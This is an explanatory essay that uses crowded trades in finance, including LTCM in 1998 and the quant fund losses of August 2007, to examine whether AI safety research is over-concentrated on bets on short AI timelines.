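# Crowded trades in finance as an analogy for concentration in AI safety research

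## What is a crowded trade, and what would its counterpart in AI safety research be?

A crowded trade is a position or strategy that many investors hold at once, so they tend to buy and sell at the same time. Investors worry about crowding because each of them is likely to earn less as more people share an opportunity, and because if they all try to sell at once, the price can fall much further than the news that prompted the selling would justify. The standard examples are the collapse of the fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the heavy losses at computer-driven stock funds during one week in August 2007.

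On the surface, AI safety research can resemble a crowded trade. Many people in the field expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and they choose projects that make the most sense if they are right. If too many of them make the same bet, one more researcher may add little, and a single wrong forecast could undermine a large share of the field's work at once. No standard text develops this analogy. Models and data support the finance side, but extending it from traders to researchers is an inference, and each mechanism needs to be checked separately.

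### Two funds and one share

A hedge fund is a private fund that pools money from wealthy individuals and institutions. Its managers have more freedom than those of an ordinary mutual fund to borrow and to bet on falling prices (US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Hedge Funds*). According to *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (Brown, Howard and Lundblad, 2022), hedge funds are an important part of most crowded trades because they trade actively, concentrate their holdings and use borrowed money.

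Two of these funds, Alder and Birch, think the same share is cheap. The prices follow an example in Pedersen's *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009). Each share the funds buy raises the price by $1, and each share they sell lowers it by $1. Alder and Birch buy eight shares each, which brings the price to $116. Traders call this effect of one's own orders *price impact*. Price impact is small in a market with high *liquidity*, where many others are ready to take the other side of a trade, and large where few are.

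Both funds are now *long* the share, which means they own it and gain if it rises. A fund with the opposite opinion could go *short* by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. A short-seller who sells at $116 and buys back at $108 makes $8 a share, but would have lost money if the price had risen. Going short also ties up money, even though it begins with a sale, because the trader has to put up capital against the position.

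Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* defines the *margin* as the part of a position that a trader must finance with their own capital, because no lender will advance the full price. *Financial leverage* means borrowing to hold more assets than one's own capital could buy. Pedersen's example limits what the funds can hold but doesn't specify their loans, so this illustration uses some invented figures. Birch holds eight shares worth $928, financed with $200 of its own money and a $728 loan. The lender requires Birch's stake to stay above 20 percent of the position's value, and it starts at a little under 22 percent.

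Alder loses money on another investment, perhaps mortgage debt, and has to sell all eight of its shares. The price drops to $108. Nothing about the company has changed, and Birch still thinks the share is cheap. But Birch's holding is now worth $864 and its debt is still $728, so its remaining stake is $136, less than 16 percent of the holding. The lender makes a *margin call*, a demand for more collateral. If Birch has no spare cash, it must sell shares. Each sale lowers the price again, so Birch has to sell three of its eight shares to bring the ratio back over 20 percent. The price ends at $105. A fall of less than 10 percent in the share price has cost Birch more than 40 percent of its capital. If Birch had bought the shares without borrowing, it would have had a smaller loss on paper and could have waited.

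Birch's sale is an example of *forced selling*, which means selling because of lenders, withdrawals or risk limits rather than a change of view. Besides margin calls, funds may have to sell because they breach their own risk limits or hit a preset maximum loss, according to *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025), a report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. Pedersen adds withdrawals by a fund's investors. A broker that has lent to a customer can often sell the customer's shares without asking first, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts.

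### What makes a trade crowded

Definitions of a crowded trade vary. A serviceable one, from Swedroe's *Crowded Trades & Tail Risk*, is that investors hold similar positions in an asset for the same reason, so they may all "trade in the same direction at about the same time".

The words about direction and time matter because every purchase is also a sale. If a thousand funds have bought a share, others have sold it to them, so the opposite trade might seem just as crowded. Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues (2020), in *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding*, call the concept "somewhat paradoxical" for this reason. Bouchaud (2021) explains in *Radical Complexity* that the two sides need not behave alike. A trade is crowded when the investors on one side are more prone to act in step than those on the other. Alder and Birch have a common reason to trade on the same day, while the scattered long-term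 investors who sold to them do not.

The size of the crowd matters relative to how much selling the market can absorb, so counting the holders is not enough. *Trading in Crowded Markets* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2025) describes how Brown and colleagues measure this. They divide the share of a company that hedge funds own by the stock's average daily trading volume, which gives roughly the number of days the funds would need to sell their shares.

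A trade can become crowded without traders copying one another. Pedersen points out that in the simplest textbook model of investment, traders who independently analyze the same data all end up with the same portfolio. Real traders use different methods and their portfolios vary much more, but sophisticated traders in the same market still hold overlapping positions because they are looking for the same thing. People who read the same evidence about AI progress can likewise arrive at the same forecast, and then the same project, without herding, so agreement among researchers is not in itself a sign that they are following a fashion.

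A crowded trade can be a good one. Bouchaud calls owning the stock market the most crowded trade of all. It has crashed many times and will again, but it has paid well over the long run, and he argues that the high return compensates investors for the crashes. Investors need to know whether the reward is large enough for the risk. The same question applies to a research field that has committed most of its people to one forecast.

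### What it means to bet on short timelines

AI safety research is work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. The technical work includes training models to behave as intended, finding out what goes on inside them, and catching them when they misbehave. Other work concerns laws, institutions and the conduct of AI companies. A central worry is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control at humanity's expense.

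*AI timelines* are estimates of how long it will be until AI has transformative effects on the world, as the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term in *Broad Timelines*, a piece from the research organization Forethought. "Short" timelines put that within a few years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines timelines by when AI fully automates AI research and development. That happens by the end of 2027 on short timelines, 2035 on medium ones, and 2045 on long ones.

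A project is a bet on short timelines to the extent that its usefulness depends on transformative AI arriving soon. In Forethought's examples, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if little time remains, while outreach to high-school students is much more useful on longer timelines, because the students need years to become researchers or officials. The same is true of backing candidates for junior political office, who may later rise to more important posts, and of building up an AI safety community in China. Choosing not to do something can also be a bet on short timelines. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the time it takes to write a paper puts off researchers whose timelines are shrinking. Those who skip the paper for that reason are betting that it would come too late to matter.

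Most such bets are partial. Forethought notes that a team formed to work on short timelines can turn to other problems if AI takes longer, so even a lost bet may produce trained people. Researchers can also bet on short timelines without being confident in them. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a wide spread of possible dates. But a researcher who accepts a wide spread still has to pick a project, and many projects are useful mainly if AI arrives in one part of that range.

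### Two meanings of "leverage"

A researcher might think short timelines unlikely and still work on them, and the usual reason involves a word that finance has already taken. Forethought uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline scenario is the true one. *Impact leverage* is a safer name. It is one of two factors in the choice, the other being the probability of the scenario:

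expected value from a scenario = probability of the scenario × impact leverage in it

The expected value of preparing for a scenario depends on how likely it is as well as how much good the work would do if it happened. Suppose a researcher gives short timelines a 30 percent chance and thinks a year of work would do three times as much good there as on longer timelines. Short-timelines work then scores 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for work on longer timelines, so it is the better choice even though short timelines are less likely. At a 20 percent chance, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and work on longer timelines is better.

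"A highly leveraged bet on short timelines" refers to impact leverage, which is different from the financial leverage in Birch's trade. Financial leverage multiplied Birch's loss and gave a lender the power to end the trade, and impact leverage has neither effect. If a researcher spends two years on work that only helps if AI arrives by 2027, and it doesn't, they have lost two years but owe nobody anything and can't face a margin call. High impact leverage can still produce crowding, since a whole field may agree on where effort counts most and go there together.

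### Three claims inside the analogy

Volpati and colleagues list three troubles that investors in a crowded strategy may face: competition for the same returns, higher trading costs because everyone's orders push the same way, and cascades in which one fund's liquidation triggers others. Research has no direct equivalent of trading costs, so a slightly different division suits the comparison better:

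1. Returns fall as others join.
2. Losses arrive together because the positions share an assumption.
3. A rush to leave makes the losses larger.

**Falling returns.** Suppose, as before, that each purchase adds $1 to the price, and that a share now at $100 will eventually pay $124. The first fund buys eight shares at an average of $104 and makes $20 a share. The second buys eight at an average of $112 and makes $12 a share, and the third pays $120 and makes $4. A fourth fund, unaware of the others, pays $128 and loses $4 a share, even though it judged the share correctly.

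Something like a crowded trade formed in 2001 and 2002, when the index provider MSCI changed which stocks were in its indices. Traders bought the shares that index funds would soon have to buy, but so many did this that prices overshot and the expected gains did not appear. The economist Jeremy Stein used the case to argue that a trader cannot know in real time how many others hold the same position. Kyle and colleagues modeled traders who underestimate the crowd. These traders take larger positions and earn less than they expect, because the price already reflects more of their information than they realize. Even in markets, the pattern has exceptions. Bouchaud observes that extra buyers ought to help a trend-following strategy, at least up to a point, because they strengthen the trend.

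Crowding affects traders through prices, and research has no price. A published result is also *non-rival*, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. If returns to research fall as more people work on it, the cause must be something else, such as duplicated work or a shortage of good problems.

**Common losses.** This claim does not require a price, and the holders need not affect one another. A *shared assumption* is a premise on which several projects depend, so that all of them lose value if it is false. If full automation of AI research comes in 2045, every project that could only have helped if it came before 2028 will have failed, whether ten people worked on such projects or a thousand. This claim looks like the easiest of the three to apply to research. How much it matters depends on how many projects depend on the date, and how heavily.

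Leaving aside Birch's loan, if Birch learns in advance that Alder must sell, its best move in Pedersen's example is to sell at the same time and buy back afterwards. The price then falls to $100 instead of $108. Birch profits by selling at $108 on average and buying back at $104, while Alder gets an average of $108 a share instead of the $112 it would have got selling alone. Pedersen adds that such rushes to sell happen only when the sales are large relative to the capital available to buy.

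A research counterpart to a crowded trade would need some way for departing researchers to damage the work of those who stay, perhaps by taking funders and collaborators with them. It would also need a reason for them to leave all at once. Researchers don't borrow against the value of a research line, so no lender can force them out, but a funder who stops renewing grants may have some of the same effect.

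Any of these claims can be true without the others. Investors who buy the same stock without borrowing will all lose money if the company fails, but no lender can force them to sell. A field could be right about short timelines and still have more people on one problem than the problem can use. It could also be wrong about timelines even if every project was well chosen and no two overlapped. The remedies differ too. Falling returns are a reason to send the next researcher to a different problem, even if short timelines are certain. Common losses are a reason to include some projects that would be useful under other timelines. The danger of a rush is mostly a reason to hold reserves and stagger funding renewals.

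## How did crowded positions turn small losses into large ones in 1998 and 2007?

Most of the losses in the two standard examples of crowding came from rushes to sell. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed after Russia stopped paying some of its debts. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call the cost of the Russian default, which set off the crisis, minuscule next to the value of American stocks and bonds. In August 2007, stock funds that owned few or no mortgages lost heavily after trouble in the American mortgage market. In both years the losses grew because funds had borrowed heavily and owned many of the same investments.

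### How selling leads to more selling

A fund with $4 million of its own capital and $100 million of assets owes its lenders $96 million and has financial leverage of 25 to 1. If the assets fall by 2 percent, to $98 million, the fund still owes $96 million, so its capital halves to $2 million and its leverage rises to 49 to 1. To get back to 25 to 1, the fund can hold only $50 million of assets, so it has to sell $48 million, almost half of what it owns.

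The size of the sale depends heavily on the borrowing. If a fund starts at leverage L, its assets fall by a fraction f, and it then returns to L, it must sell this share of its original assets:

share sold = (L − 1) × f

After a 2 percent fall in the value of its assets, a fund with leverage of 25 to 1 would have to sell 48 percent of them, while a fund with leverage of 2 to 1 would have to sell only 2 percent.

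As with Alder and Birch, the sale lowers the price for everyone else who holds the same assets, some of whom may then have to sell too. How far the price falls depends on how many funds hold those assets. Suppose that every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1 percent, and that each round of sales goes through just before the price moves. The table starts with the same 2 percent fall and varies only the number of identical funds.

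| Funds with the same holdings | Total sales in the first round | Further fall in price | Capital left to each fund, from $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48 million | 0.5% | $1.73 million |
| 5 | $240 million | 4.2% | $0.46 million |
| 10 | $480 million | 4.8% in the first round alone | None |

A single fund sells a little more after the first round and then stops. Five funds go through several rounds and lose almost nine-tenths of their capital. With ten funds, each fund loses $2.4 million in the first round on the assets it has kept, more than the $2 million of capital it had left. All the funds made the same trade with the same borrowing, and a manager who looks only at their own fund's accounts can't tell how many other funds hold the trade.

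Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this loop a *loss spiral*. They add a *margin spiral*, in which the lenders also change their terms. Their model has customers who want to trade but don't all arrive at once, speculators who buy from the early sellers and wait for buyers to arrive, and financiers who lend to the speculators. Market liquidity then depends on *funding liquidity*, which is how easily speculators can get money to trade.

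Lenders can reset the margin in each period to limit their possible losses. When a price drops, they may not know whether bad news or a temporary shortage of buyers caused it. If large price moves also tend to cluster, the cautious response is to demand a higher margin. Suppose lenders raise the margin for the fund in the example from 4 percent to 5 percent after the price falls. The fund's remaining $2 million now supports only $40 million of assets, so it must sell $58 million instead of $48 million. The extra sales lower the price further, which gives lenders another reason to raise margins.

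In the model, lenders who know that a price drop is temporary can safely lower margins and steady the market, because a price below the asset's true value gives them a cushion against further falls. The history of S&P 500 stock index futures, a widely traded contract, looks more like the harmful case, in which margins rise. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange raised margins on these futures during the crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007. In October 1987 they went from $5,000 to $15,000 a contract.

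The model also explains how a small loss can have a large effect. While speculators have plenty of capital, losing a little of it does not affect the market. Once they are near their borrowing limit, a slightly larger loss can tip the market from easy trading and low margins to difficult trading and high margins, and there may be no stable state in between. Speculators in the model therefore do best to keep some borrowing capacity unused.

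### Long-Term Capital Management

LTCM opened in early 1994, run by managers with strong reputations as traders and financial theorists. The main official account of its near-failure is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators.

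One of LTCM's main strategies was the *convergence trade*, a bet that two related prices will move closer together. A fund might buy a bond that looks cheap and short a similar bond that looks expensive. If all bonds rise or fall together, the gain on one side roughly cancels the loss on the other. The fund makes money when the gap between the two prices narrows. These gaps are usually small, so a fund needs to borrow heavily and take very large positions to earn much from them.

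LTCM's investors earned about 40 percent a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and a little under 20 percent in 1997. At the end of 1997 the fund returned $2.7 billion to them, which reduced its capital by 36 percent, to $4.8 billion. It apparently kept its positions as large as before, so its financial leverage rose.

On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued the ruble and declared a moratorium on its debts. Investors around the world got out of risky or hard-to-sell assets and bought the safest ones they could find. LTCM had bet that price gaps would narrow, but they widened in many markets at once. Its capital had already fallen to $4.1 billion by the end of July. In August it lost another $1.8 billion, leaving $2.3 billion.

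On August 31 LTCM still had more than $125 billion of assets. The President's Working Group puts its leverage at over 25 to 1, based on the $4.8 billion of capital it had at the start of the year. Dividing by the $2.3 billion it had left gives about 54 to 1. LTCM was in the same position as the fund in the worked example after its 2 percent loss, except that LTCM could not simply sell. It had over 60,000 trades, and in a few futures markets it held well above 10 percent of all outstanding contracts. Positions that large would have been hard to sell in normal times, and in September 1998 most large financial firms were trying to reduce their own risks.

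LTCM's lenders and trading partners also became stricter. Bear Stearns, the firm that handled most of its trades, demanded collateral against possible losses while trades were settled. Other firms asked for as much collateral as they could get, often by valuing LTCM's positions at what they might sell for in a liquidation. This resembles the margin spiral, although these firms had good reason to worry about LTCM itself, apart from the state of the market.

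By September 21, another bad move in prices could have caused LTCM to default within two days. LTCM estimated that its failure would cause its 17 largest trading partners to lose between $3 billion and $5 billion in total, partly because they would all have to sell or replace positions in the same markets at the same time. On September 23, after another group's offer for the portfolio had fallen through, fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 percent of the fund and control of its operations. The original owners kept the rest. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged a settlement but contributed no money.

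The President's Working Group blames excessive borrowing, lenders who asked too few questions, and diversification that failed when LTCM needed it. The fund held bonds, stocks and derivatives in North America, Europe and Asia, and its managers expected losses in one market to be largely unrelated to losses in another. But most of its trades relied on the same strategy, which paid off only if price gaps narrowed. A research funder could make the same mistake by funding work on a dozen topics that all depend on AI arriving by a certain date.

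With $125 billion of assets and very little capital, LTCM could have got into trouble without anyone copying it. The argument that it was in a crowded trade comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed people in the market and studied price movements for *Long-Term Capital Management and the Sociology of Arbitrage* (2003). He argued that LTCM's success had led other firms to imitate it, and that their overlapping positions formed a "superportfolio" that no one managed as a whole. When the superportfolio began to unravel in 1998, other traders abandoned these positions even though the price gaps had become more attractive, and their sales moved prices further against LTCM.

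MacKenzie's account and the official one give different reasons why so many of LTCM's trades lost money together. In the official account, investors everywhere suddenly wanted safety, so every bet on narrowing gaps did badly. These common losses could have happened even if LTCM had been the only fund with these trades. MacKenzie adds that funds holding the same trades caused one another further losses by selling. Both explanations can be true, and they are hard to separate because a general flight to safety would itself have pushed other holders to sell. MacKenzie also emphasizes imitation, which is open to some doubt because Pedersen points out that funds can have similar holdings without copying one another, though the danger to LTCM would have been the same whether or not others had copied it.

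### The quant funds in August 2007

LTCM was one enormous fund in markets where selling could be difficult. In August 2007, many stock funds lost money, and they mostly traded American shares, which are among the easiest assets in the world to sell. Their managers were *quants*, who write explicit trading rules and have computers carry them out across thousands of stocks. Some rules are based on *value*, which means buying shares that seem cheap relative to a company's profits or assets and shorting expensive ones. Others are based on *momentum*, which means buying shares that have done well in recent months and shorting those that have done badly. Many of these funds were *market-neutral*, meaning they held about as much short as long, so a rise or fall in the whole stock market should have had little effect on them. Pedersen cites estimates that quants had long and short positions worth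 $300 billion to $400 billion in mid-2007.

Pedersen gives a likely sequence of events. Banks and hedge funds lost money on mortgage-related investments in June. In July some of them began selling whatever they could sell easily, including shares, to raise cash. Some banks closed trading desks, including quant desks. Funds that invest in hedge funds hit preset loss limits and had to withdraw their money, some of it from quant funds.

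Funds do not publish their trades, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the week indirectly. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a very simple market-neutral strategy and looked at how it would have done on each day. The strategy buys the stocks that did worst yesterday and shorts the ones that did best. With N stocks, the position in each one is

position today = −(1/N) × (the stock's return yesterday − the average return of all N stocks yesterday)

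A stock that beat the average by 2 percentage points gets a short position twice as large as one that beat it by 1 point. The long and short positions add up to zero.

In normal times this strategy makes money before trading costs, because some of the previous day's price moves came from a temporary excess of buyers or sellers and tend to reverse. It loses money when those moves continue, as happens when someone with a large portfolio sells the same stocks day after day. Khandani and Lo could therefore treat losses in their simulation as a sign that someone was unwinding a large long-short portfolio, even if no fund followed the strategy exactly.

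Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on several thousand American stocks from 1995 to August 2007. The average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.57 percent in 1998 and 0.13 percent in 2007. These figures ignore trading costs, and no fund could have earned them in practice, but the decline fits what managers of such funds reported. Over the same years, far more money went into similar strategies. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to this competition and partly to better trading technology and calmer markets.

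Investors still expected the returns they were used to, and a manager whose strategy earns less can make up the difference by borrowing. Khandani and Lo measure this borrowing with a regulatory ratio that adds the long and short positions and divides by capital, so $1 long and $1 short on $1 of capital counts as 2 to 1. A fund would have needed a ratio of almost 9 to 1 in 2007 to earn what the strategy had earned at 2 to 1 in 1998. If funds respond to falling returns by borrowing more, a rush to sell becomes more likely and more damaging. Managers would find it difficult to stop this by agreement, since each would do better by borrowing more while the others held back.

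The table shows the simulated returns for the week of August 6, first with $1 long and $1 short per dollar of capital, then with $4 of each, or 8-to-1 leverage.

| Day in August 2007 | $1 long and $1 short | $4 long and $4 short |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

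At 8 to 1 leverage, a fund that followed the strategy would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. An ordinary investor would have noticed nothing unusual at first, because the S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday before falling almost 3 percent on Thursday. The press reported that some of the most successful quant funds had lost 5 to 30 percent so far that month. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which should almost never happen under the usual statistical assumptions.

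Pedersen finds the same pattern with different methods. He followed a portfolio based on value and momentum minute by minute, scaled so that its typical yearly fluctuation would be 6 percent, and found that it lost about 25 percent in four days. It lost money in 90 percent of all ten-minute intervals on the Tuesday and made money in 75 percent of them on the Friday. A large, continuing sale might move prices this steadily in one direction, which news doesn't usually do. In his view, the huge number of standard deviations means only that the risk models were wrong for this kind of event. The models were based on periods when news about companies drove prices, and those periods contained little information about what happens when many similar portfolios are for sale.

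Khandani and Lo call their explanation the *unwind hypothesis*. They propose that a large market-neutral portfolio, perhaps belonging to a bank or to a fund with mortgage losses elsewhere, was sold quickly on August 7 and 8. The sale lowered the prices of shares that quants tended to own and raised the prices of those they had shorted, so other quants lost money. Many of them cut their positions before Thursday's opening, which was sensible for each fund but increased the losses for all of them. The selling had ended by the close on Thursday, and on Friday prices moved most of the way back.

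A thought experiment in the same paper shows that this has little to do with the quality of the strategy. Every American stock has an identification number. In the experiment, several large funds buy all the stocks with odd numbers and short those with even numbers. There is no reason for this to make or lose money. But if one fund has to close its positions quickly, odd-numbered stocks will fall, even-numbered ones will rise, and every other fund with the same strategy will take a loss.

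The simulation showed hardly any strain during the LTCM crisis in August 1998. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms then combined bond trading with this kind of stock trading, that less money was in the stock strategies, and that the funds using them borrowed less. By 2007, trouble with mortgages could spread to shares through firms that held both.

### A closer look at the same week

Khandani and Lo (2008) studied these events again in a second paper with the same main title, using more realistic portfolios and much finer data. They ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index by five common measures. Three were value measures, which compare a company's book value, earnings or cash flow with its share price. The other two were momentum in the share price and in earnings. For each measure, they simulated a portfolio that bought the top tenth of companies and shorted the bottom tenth. They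 also used records of about 805 million trades from July to September 2007.

The value portfolios had already been losing money since early July, but that alone could just mean that investors had lost interest in cheap stocks. Khandani and Lo therefore tested whether the stocks with extreme rankings, which quants were most likely to hold or short, were also trading unusually heavily. In early August the rankings explained over 10 percent of the differences in trading volume between stocks, whereas before July they had always explained less than 5 percent. This is stronger evidence of an unwind than the losses are, because it connects the unusual trading to the stocks that quant methods select.

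Using five-minute data, they place a short unwind on August 1, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the market open until about 1 p.m. The earlier paper had put the start on August 7 because the daily version of the strategy still made a small profit on August 6. The five-minute version, applied to all stocks, had its first losing day on August 6.

Losses became much larger on Wednesday the 8th, even though trading linked to the five measures was not much heavier than earlier in the week, except in stocks with extreme price momentum. Khandani and Lo's explanation is that buyers withdrew. A *market maker* stands ready to buy when others want to sell and to sell when others want to buy, and earns a little on each trade. The official market makers on the exchanges had a duty to keep trading in bad times, but by 2007 hedge funds with fast computers were doing much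 of the same work without that duty. To estimate how market makers were doing, Khandani and Lo simulated buying the stocks that had done worst over the past five minutes, shorting those that had done best, and holding both for the next five minutes. The average trade lost about 0.01 percent on both Monday and Tuesday, and almost 0.19 percent on Wednesday. They conjecture that after two losing days some of the fast-trading funds stopped or cut back, and that the remaining sales then moved prices much further.

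The market makers' withdrawal is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence for the unwind. The paper's estimate of price impact, which should rise when market makers leave, also fits the withdrawal imperfectly. It was already high before the week began, and it jumped again on Friday the 10th, two days after the supposed withdrawal and the same day prices recovered.

### Was the selling forced?

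The common description of August 2007 as a forced liquidation is an inference from simulated portfolios and public trading data. Khandani and Lo had no access to the records of the funds or their lenders, and they ask readers to be skeptical. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later they doubted this, and thought that even those directly involved may not have understood everything that was happening.

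The quick recovery is good evidence that sales, not bad news about the companies, had moved the prices. If investors had learned that the shares were worth less, there would have been no reason for prices to recover so soon. Pedersen, who drew on the experience of people at the quant firm AQR, reaches the same conclusion. He also reports that some *prime brokers*, the firms that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades, thought quants had cut their positions by about half in total.

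Why the first sellers sold is much less clear. Given the speed of the sales, Khandani and Lo think a margin call or an order to cut risk at a firm with mortgage losses is likely. But they say an outsider can't tell this from a voluntary decision. Several managers may have looked at the mortgage market in early August and decided to borrow less, without realizing how many others held the same stocks or how far their own sales would move prices.

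The version in which funds sold voluntarily is more interesting for a comparison with research, where nobody faces margin calls. It would mean that a rush to sell can begin with careful people responding to the same worrying news in the same reasonable way. Even then, falling prices spread the losses from one fund to the next, and borrowing made them worse.

### Who gained from the recovery

A fund that had followed the simulated strategy with $4 long and $4 short for each dollar of capital, starting with $100 on Tuesday morning, would have had about $75 left on Thursday evening. Friday's gain would have brought it back to $93 if it had kept the same leverage, but only to $84 if it had halved its positions before Friday. If it had sold everything, it would have stayed at $75. By the close on Monday, August 13, all five of the more realistic portfolios in the 2008 study were back within 2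 percent of their level on the previous Wednesday morning, but a manager who had sold in between missed some or all of the recovery.

To stay in, a fund needed lenders who would let it keep its positions after it had lost a quarter of its capital, and on Thursday evening nobody could be sure that prices would turn the next day. In the simulations for the 2008 paper, an investor with money to spare who bought the stocks that had been pushed down and shorted those that had been pushed up at the close on August 8 or 9, then held for five days, would have made between 8 and 9 percent without extra borrowing.

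How often a lender checks a portfolio's value can also affect whether a fund survives. Khandani and Lo give the example of a loan that ends if the portfolio loses 20 percent. If the portfolio holds continuously priced shares, the lender can end the loan as soon as the loss reaches 20 percent, even if the portfolio recovers right afterwards. If it holds private contracts valued once a month, a brief fall may have no consequences. But they suspect that if the unwind had involved such contracts, the losses would have been larger and the recovery much slower, because buyers would have taken longer to work out that the prices were too low.

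LTCM had many such contracts, and its trading partners revalued them daily to decide how much collateral to ask for, so its owners could not wait to see whether the price gaps would eventually narrow. When the fourteen firms took over in September 1998, they acquired the right to 90% of the portfolio's future earnings.

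## Do crowded strategies earn less and crash harder in general?

Studies covering dozens of strategies and thousands of stocks have found that crowded strategies tend to earn less. The evidence that crowding also causes crashes is weaker, except where the investors have borrowed heavily. Long-Term Capital Management and the quant funds of August 2007 can't settle either question, because people remember them for how badly they went, and other crowded trades may have ended without a crash.

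### How followers use up a profit

In the earlier example of a share that starts at $100 and will eventually pay $124, each fund that bought pushed the price closer to $124 and left less profit for the next. This didn't require anyone to panic or sell in a hurry. Short-sellers similarly reduce the profit left in overpriced shares by pushing their prices down.

The first fund also made a quick gain, because the second fund's purchases raised the price from $108 to $116. A strategy may therefore look best while more funds are still adopting it, even though its future returns are already falling.

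The price may not reach $124. If buying and later selling the share costs $2 in total, nobody has a reason to bid above $122. The share might also fall for an unrelated reason in the meantime, so careful investors will limit how much they buy.

### What happens after publication

Finance journals have published many studies of characteristics that predict stock returns, such as a low price relative to profits. Anyone who reads one can trade on it, so comparing returns before and after publication gives a rough test of how followers affect a strategy. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they simulated a portfolio that bought the 20% of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorted the 20% with the lowest.

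McLean and Pontiff then compared three periods: the years covered by the original study's data, the gap between the end of those data and publication, and the years after publication. The gap, which averaged a little under five years, lets them separate statistical luck from learning by investors. Researchers test many characteristics, and some will seem to predict returns by chance. If they test 100 useless characteristics and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, about five will look like discoveries. The apparent returns from those five should vanish as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the paper.

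Other predictors may work because the stocks they pick are risky and investors want a higher return for holding them. Those returns should continue after publication, since reading about a risk doesn't make investors more willing to bear it. Returns that come from wrong prices should shrink once traders read about them.

| | Change in returns before publication | Change in returns after publication |
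|---|---|---|
| If the predictor was only luck | Fall to zero | Stay at zero |
| If it was a reward for risk | None | None |
| If it was mispricing that investors learn about from the journal | None | Fall |
| What McLean and Pontiff found, on average | 26% lower | 58% lower |

In the original data, the average portfolio earned 0.58 percent a month. Returns were 0.15 percentage points lower between the end of that data and publication, and 0.34 points lower after publication. None of the explanations fits these figures on its own, and McLean and Pontiff could statistically reject both the hypothesis that the returns disappeared completely and the hypothesis that they did not change.

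They treat the 26 percent drop as the most that luck could explain, because some traders will have heard about a result before publication. They therefore estimate that investors who learned from publication caused at least the further drop of 32 percentage points.

Trading became much cheaper over the same decades, which could have reduced returns even if the predictors had never been published. To check this, McLean and Pontiff compared each portfolio with the others in the same month, when some predictors had been published and others had not. The drop after publication was still 53 percent.

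They found indirect evidence of the followers. After publication, trading volume in the relevant stocks rose, and short-sellers concentrated more on the stocks that each study had identified as bad investments. Returns stayed higher for portfolios of stocks that are difficult to trade or risky to hold on their own, whose prices followers would find harder to correct.

After a predictor appeared in a journal, the portfolio built on it also became more correlated with portfolios built on other published predictors and less correlated with those built on predictors still unpublished. McLean and Pontiff suggest this may be because the same kind of investor now traded all the published strategies. If so, strategies based on unrelated reasoning can start to lose money together because they share investors. A shared funder might similarly link unrelated lines of research.

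Returns fell slowly and unevenly. In the first two years after publication they were about the same as in most of the gap before it, and they fell further starting in the third year. Dividing the data this finely makes the estimates less reliable, and the publication date is only a rough guide to when investors learn of a strategy. McLean and Pontiff also checked whether new money at first supports strategies whose holdings change slowly, as the second fund's purchases helped the first fund in the example. They found some sign of this, but it wasn't statistically significant.

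Some strategies didn't fade at first. McLean and Pontiff mention that Jegadeesh and Titman, whose 1993 paper made momentum famous among academics, later found that the strategy's returns rose after publication.

### Estimating a crowd from its orders

Momentum looked much worse when Volpati and colleagues studied it with more recent data. They tried to detect a strategy's followers from the flow of orders, without knowing who had placed each order.

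They started with the holdings that the strategy would ideally have in each stock on each day. An investor who moved to these holdings immediately would spend too much on trading, so they assumed a gradual adjustment over several months. The daily changes in these slower holdings show what a follower would be buying and selling. They then measured the actual balance of orders in each stock:

trade imbalance = (trades started by buyers − trades started by sellers) / all trades counted

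The imbalance is +1 if buyers started every trade that day and −1 if sellers did. If many investors follow the strategy, the imbalance should correlate with the trades the strategy requires.

For momentum, Volpati and colleagues found a correlation of a little over 1 percent in size across about 1,600 American stocks between 2011 and 2018, which is small but too regular to be chance. The correlation was unexpectedly negative, meaning that sellers started slightly more trades in the stocks that momentum investors should have been buying. Volpati and colleagues think this is because momentum investors mostly post an offer to buy and wait, so the seller who accepts it counts as having started the trade. A second dataset, which records whether large institutions' orders were to buy or sell, supports this explanation because the correlation there is positive.

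They then compared momentum's profit with the cost of trading alongside its other followers. The correlation between momentum holdings and later returns, which measures the strategy's profit, was about 0.1 percent. The correlation between momentum trades and same-day returns, which measures how far followers move prices against themselves, was about 0.2 percent. In their model, trading costs are half the second correlation, or 0.1 percent, which cancels the profit. They conclude that simple factor investing, or choosing stocks by well-known characteristics such as momentum, is "close to saturation".

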